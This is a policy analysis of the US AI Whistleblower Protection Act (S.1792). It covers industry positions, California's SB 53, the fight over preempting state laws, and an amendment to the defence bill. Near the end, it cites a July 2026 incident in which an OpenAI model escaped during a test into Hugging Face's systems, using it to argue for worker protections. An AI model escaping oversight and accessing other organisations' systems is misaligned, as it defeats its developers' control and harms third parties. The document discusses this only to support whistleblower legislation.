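Meta's treatment of a former employee gives some reason to doubt that it would welcome the bill. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. The bill limits forced arbitration, but it would do little to help an author in a similar dispute because it does not protect public statements.

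Microsoft's lobbying is even weaker evidence of its view of the bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) reports that companies including Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied before President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. A person or company can oppose state regulation and still support federal whistleblower protection. Bullock and Arnold note that Obernolte, who leads the House bill, was also the driving force behind an earlier attempt to block state AI laws.

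The positions of three major trade groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and NetChoice, are also unclear. Industry groups opposed the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). But that draft covers subjects ranging from cybersecurity to education, so their opposition does not show what they think of the whistleblower bill.

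Quiver Quantitative, which tracks legislation and corporate lobbying, lists no companies lobbying on S.1792. This is weak evidence that none did, because an automated count can miss filings that mention AI legislation without a bill number, and this one covers only the Senate version.

The companies may have stayed silent because they see little to object to, or because they decided not to spend effort on a bill that looked unlikely to pass. In December 2025, Transformer rated new federal protections as unlikely in the short term. The companies may also have wanted to avoid awkward questions about their own contracts, which public opposition would have invited after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

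### The companies' record on California's law

Companies' responses to California's SB 53, which included whistleblower protections, give some indirect evidence of how they view such protections. A year earlier, AI companies had widely opposed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that the governor vetoed. Transformer reports that xAI and Anthropic eventually backed SB 1047, although Anthropic criticised its whistleblower provisions. A company may therefore accept the principle of protecting whistleblowers and still object to a bill's wording.

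SB 53 met less resistance. About two months after the governor signed it, Transformer reported that Anthropic had openly supported the law and that no individual AI company had overtly opposed it. In its endorsement, Anthropic listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the law's provisions. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 as well, but did not say when that support began. Transformer had named only Anthropic as an open supporter.

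The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, publicly opposed SB 53. It is hard to tell from this whether the group would also oppose the federal bill, since SB 53 also requires companies to publish information about their safety practices. The group may have objected to that requirement rather than to the worker protections.

Companies that accepted SB 53 accepted much narrower whistleblower protection than the federal bill offers. Sayidali and colleagues say that SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people eligible for protection. A company could be comfortable with those limits and still worry about a federal law that covers contractors and has no fixed casualty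 threshold.

### Company policies and a legal threat

AI companies can also promise whistleblowers protection in their own policies. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees, and noted that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute that followed. In December 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, welcomed this and wanted companies to also publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them.

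Such policies may encourage staff to report problems early, but a company can rewrite its own policy. A policy also doesn't entitle a fired worker to take a complaint to the Labor Department, and it creates no statutory right to return to the job. Publishing a policy is some evidence that a company takes internal reports seriously, but it isn't evidence that the company wants Congress to make retaliation illegal.

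At least one AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter, Koch told Transformer. He said AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the campaign began. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so the company's account is missing. The dispute concerned AIWI's campaign, not the bill.

### What the bill would cost employers

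Bullock and Arnold argue most fully that the bill would place little burden on employers. A company could comply simply by not retaliating against people who make lawful reports. The bill would not delay a product, require a safety test or prescribe how a company should manage risk. They think this light burden may explain why some commentators who are usually wary of AI regulation, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. Koch adds that whistleblower laws often benefit companies, which respond by improving their internal channels and so hear about problems sooner.

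Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, tells companies to preserve messages about AI concerns, train managers, and revise their reporting policies and nondisclosure agreements. It also warns of complaints based on "subjective concerns", such as a worker's view that safeguards are inadequate. The bill would not directly require these preparations, but many employers would sensibly make them, because a company that fired someone who had made a report would need strong evidence that it had another reason. The cost to each employer would probably be modest, but many employers use AI, so the total could be large.

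The risk that disgruntled employees will leak trade secrets is a more serious concern for AI companies, though Bullock and Arnold think the bill's short list of recipients addresses it. Transformer attributes a similar fear to executives in general but names none who have raised it against the bill.

Fisher Phillips does not oppose the bill either, but it suggests that industry groups may want to "weigh in on the bill's scope", especially if it covers every employer that uses AI. Those groups could lobby to limit the bill to AI developers, which would leave protections for researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic largely intact.

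## Preemption and the search for a route through Congress, December 2025 to December 2026

Neither version of the bill has made much progress on its own. The Senate referred S.1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) the day Grassley introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 1792: AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), a tracking page updated that June, still listed the referral as the only action. The House referred its version to the Committee on Education and Workforce the same day, and another tracker, BillTrack50, showed no further action in March 2026. The bill's sponsors have since put whistleblower protections into other legislation, while a larger dispute has grown over whether Congress should block state AI laws.

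### Cosponsors and committees

The Senate bill has gained one cosponsor since its introduction. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined the original five on 8 October 2025, according to PolicyRisk. The six cosponsors, not counting Grassley, are four Democrats and two Republicans. Only one of the six sits on the 23-member HELP committee, by Legisletter's count.

BillTrack50 lists seven House cosponsors alongside Obernolte. Six are Democrats: Lieu, Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Josh Harder, Mike Levin and Eugene Vindman. The seventh, John Moolenaar, is a Republican.

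These cosponsor counts are small, but such counts are poor predictors of what a committee will do. Legisletter also tracks a paid-leave bill that was still in committee with 201 House cosponsors and a contractor-status bill that had reached the full House's calendar with 23. A committee's chair largely decides which bills get a vote, and Cassidy, who chairs HELP, has not cosponsored this one.

The same page lists one organisation lobbying on S.1792, a software trade group called BSA The Software Alliance, with eight filings. Quiver Quantitative's tracker, however, had shown no companies lobbying on the bill. Lobbying disclosures generally name the bills a group worked on but not its position, so the filings are evidence that part of the industry is interested in the bill, but not that it opposes it.

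### The December 2025 letter

Preemption is when a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The bill would not block any state AI laws, but Obernolte, its lead House sponsor, has also led efforts in Congress to block them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike one such proposal in 2025. Late that year, some of the bill's supporters worried about a deal in which Congress would protect whistleblowers in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

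On 2 December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organisations and seven individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they strongly supported the bill but said its protections "must never be traded for preemption". The signatories included Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, two of the former OpenAI employees behind the Right to Warn letter; Lawrence Lessig, who had represented that group; and Stuart Russell, who had endorsed its letter.

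The signatories mainly argued that whistleblower protections depend on other laws. Many states protect workers who report legal violations, and in 47 states a worker fired for reporting a breach of state public policy may have a claim under judge-made law. But if Congress blocked a state rule on automated decisions, for example, an employee who discovered a hiring tool breaking that rule would be left with what the signatories called "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".

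This argument works well for state whistleblower laws but less well for the bill. The bill covers breaches of federal law and mishandled dangers, so blocking state AI laws would not reduce what workers could report under it. The signatories made a stronger point when they said that reports might achieve less. An official who learns of a danger that breaks no law can publicise it or call a hearing, but usually can't fine the company or order it to stop. Workers might reasonably decide that such a report was not worth the risk to their careers. The bill would depend more directly on state AI laws if Congress adopted the amendment from AIWI and CARMA, which would let workers report breaches of those laws.

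The signatories also assumed a very broad form of preemption. They warned that preemption would remove the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, but a federal law could, depending on its wording, block state rules on AI models and leave state employment protections in place.

### What a trade would mean in California

Of the state laws, SB 53 overlaps most obviously with the bill. It protects employees who report dangers even when the company has broken no law, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill requires only a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues say that where this phrase appears in the law for federal employees, courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

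Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a model recommends wrong drug doses that could seriously injure 30 hospital patients. The danger falls below SB 53's threshold. S.1792 would protect the engineer for reporting it to a regulator if it was reasonable to believe that the company was not dealing with it properly.

The December signatories' main example makes a stronger case under the bill than under SB 53. They cited the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose family sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's responses to his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, and the signatories thought that legal protection for employees who reported such concerns externally might have saved his life. A warning about one user would fall far below SB 53's threshold. An employee who warned that the product was endangering many vulnerable teenagers would have a stronger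 claim under the bill, though not a certain one.

So a worker in California who wanted to report a danger might be better off after a trade, even if it removed SB 53's whistleblower clause. The people with the most to lose would be those whom other state AI laws protect, such as job applicants and children. That is a serious reason to reject the trade, but its force depends mostly on the value of state regulation. Someone who thinks state AI laws do more harm than good could support the trade and still care as much about whistleblowers.

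### Two House packages

The bill's House sponsors have each worked on larger AI legislation that includes whistleblower protections. Lieu's, which came first, would also act against deepfakes and non-consensual images, require the United States to take part in international bodies that set AI standards, and create a prize competition for AI research. Its whistleblower provisions cover people who report AI safety risks or violations, according to *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026), a CNBC report dated 27 May and republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The report does not describe who would qualify or what remedies they would have.

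Lieu's package left out preemption and testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure and education. "It is not designed to be controversial," he told CNBC, adding that he wanted to get something done before the end of the term. He built the package from other members' bipartisan bills and the recommendations of a House task force on AI that he led with Obernolte. Obernolte backed it, which suggests that he does not see preemption as a condition of protecting whistleblowers, although he was already preparing his own package.

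Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that package on 4 June as a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

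Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, creating national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. But as Roll Call points out, the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Whatever Congress enacted would therefore probably override the whistleblower clause in SB 53, the California law in question.

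What workers would get in return is less clear. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft shares "to an extent" the strengths they see in Grassley's whistleblower bill, such as protecting reports based on a reasonable belief and barring forced arbitration. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, chiefly because workers could use it to report dangers that are not illegal. The draft's safety rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and set about the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53. If the draft's whistleblower clause also used that definition, workers would lose a state protection and gain a federal one with much the same gap.

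The draft came close to the bargain that the December signatories had ruled out, although its ban on state legislation would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the first six groups to endorse the whistleblower bill, opposed the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also rejected the preemption, and neither group's objection was to protecting whistleblowers.

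Obernolte said in June that he wanted comments on the draft before introducing it. A discussion draft has no bill number and no committee can vote on it, so at that point it was further from becoming law than the whistleblower bill.

### The defence bill

Grassley and Coons tried a different route, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to this annual defence policy bill because Congress almost always passes it. On 24 June 2026 the two senators submitted amendment 6115 to S.4784, the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as "nearly identical" to those in the whistleblower bill and thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They mentioned no preemption attached to it.

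They also write that the NDAA version strengthens the proposal by covering contractors as well as employees and providing meaningful remedies. But S.1792 already does both, so the amendment's advantage was that it was attached to the NDAA.

According to that day's *Congressional Record*, the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table". This means that the senators had filed it and could ask for a vote on it later, not that the Senate had rejected it. Filing it was a small step, since the same day's list contains more than 230 proposed changes to S.4784 and most amendments to a defence bill never get a vote.

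In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the NDAA over President Trump's war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification rules for voters and had already stalled in the Senate. These disputes were unrelated to AI, but they made the defence bill a much less dependable vehicle for other legislation than usual.

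By October, the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the defense bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated 6 October. Nine days later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. This suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version, and so could not yet have added the whistleblower amendment to one.

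The amendment could be adopted without a separate vote. Committee leaders often gather agreed changes into a single "manager's amendment", and negotiators can add provisions to the final text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was backing language on organised retail crime in the Senate's manager's amendment, so measures with little connection to defence were still being considered. It remains unclear whether the whistleblower amendment received a vote or was included in the final NDAA.

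### The Hugging Face incident as an argument

The OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 gave supporters a new example. In August, Sayidali and colleagues used a hypothetical employee, who foresees the escape and warns the government, in a longer argument about when to pass whistleblower protections. Congress had protected whistleblowers in the financial industry through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the accounting fraud at Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues argued that lawmakers already know how AI companies discourage staff from speaking and have no reason to wait for a catastrophe.

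The incident is good evidence that an AI company can lose control of a model during a test, and that other organisations may suffer as a result. It also supports a lower threshold than SB 53's, since an employee who foresaw a break-in at another technology company might have struggled to show that it could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires. But this employee is hypothetical, and the argument would be stronger if someone at OpenAI had foreseen the escape and kept quiet for fear of being fired.

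The bill would not have guaranteed protection either, because the employee would have had to describe a specific danger that OpenAI was mishandling. A worry that powerful models might escape would probably have been too general, but a warning that this model could find new vulnerabilities and that this environment gave it a path to the internet would have had a much better chance.

### The January deadline

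The bill has until 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends. The whistleblower amendment will lapse with S.4784 on the same day unless its wording is in an NDAA that becomes law. With so little time left, the NDAA is a more realistic route than separate committee and floor votes in both chambers.

If the protections don't pass, their sponsors can introduce the same text in the new Congress. It would get new numbers and go back to committee, and cosponsors would have to sign on again. Grassley's term runs until January 2029, so he could lead the Senate bill again.

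The midterms matter more for the committees, because the majority party in each chamber chooses the chairs, and new chairs could be more or less willing than their predecessors to give the bill a hearing. If control changes, the bill could still have a sponsor in the majority party, since a Republican and a Democrat have led it together in each chamber. A change of majority could affect the bargaining over preemption more than it affects sponsorship, because the majority largely decides whether the House and Senate consider whistleblower protection separately or as part of a package that overrides state law.
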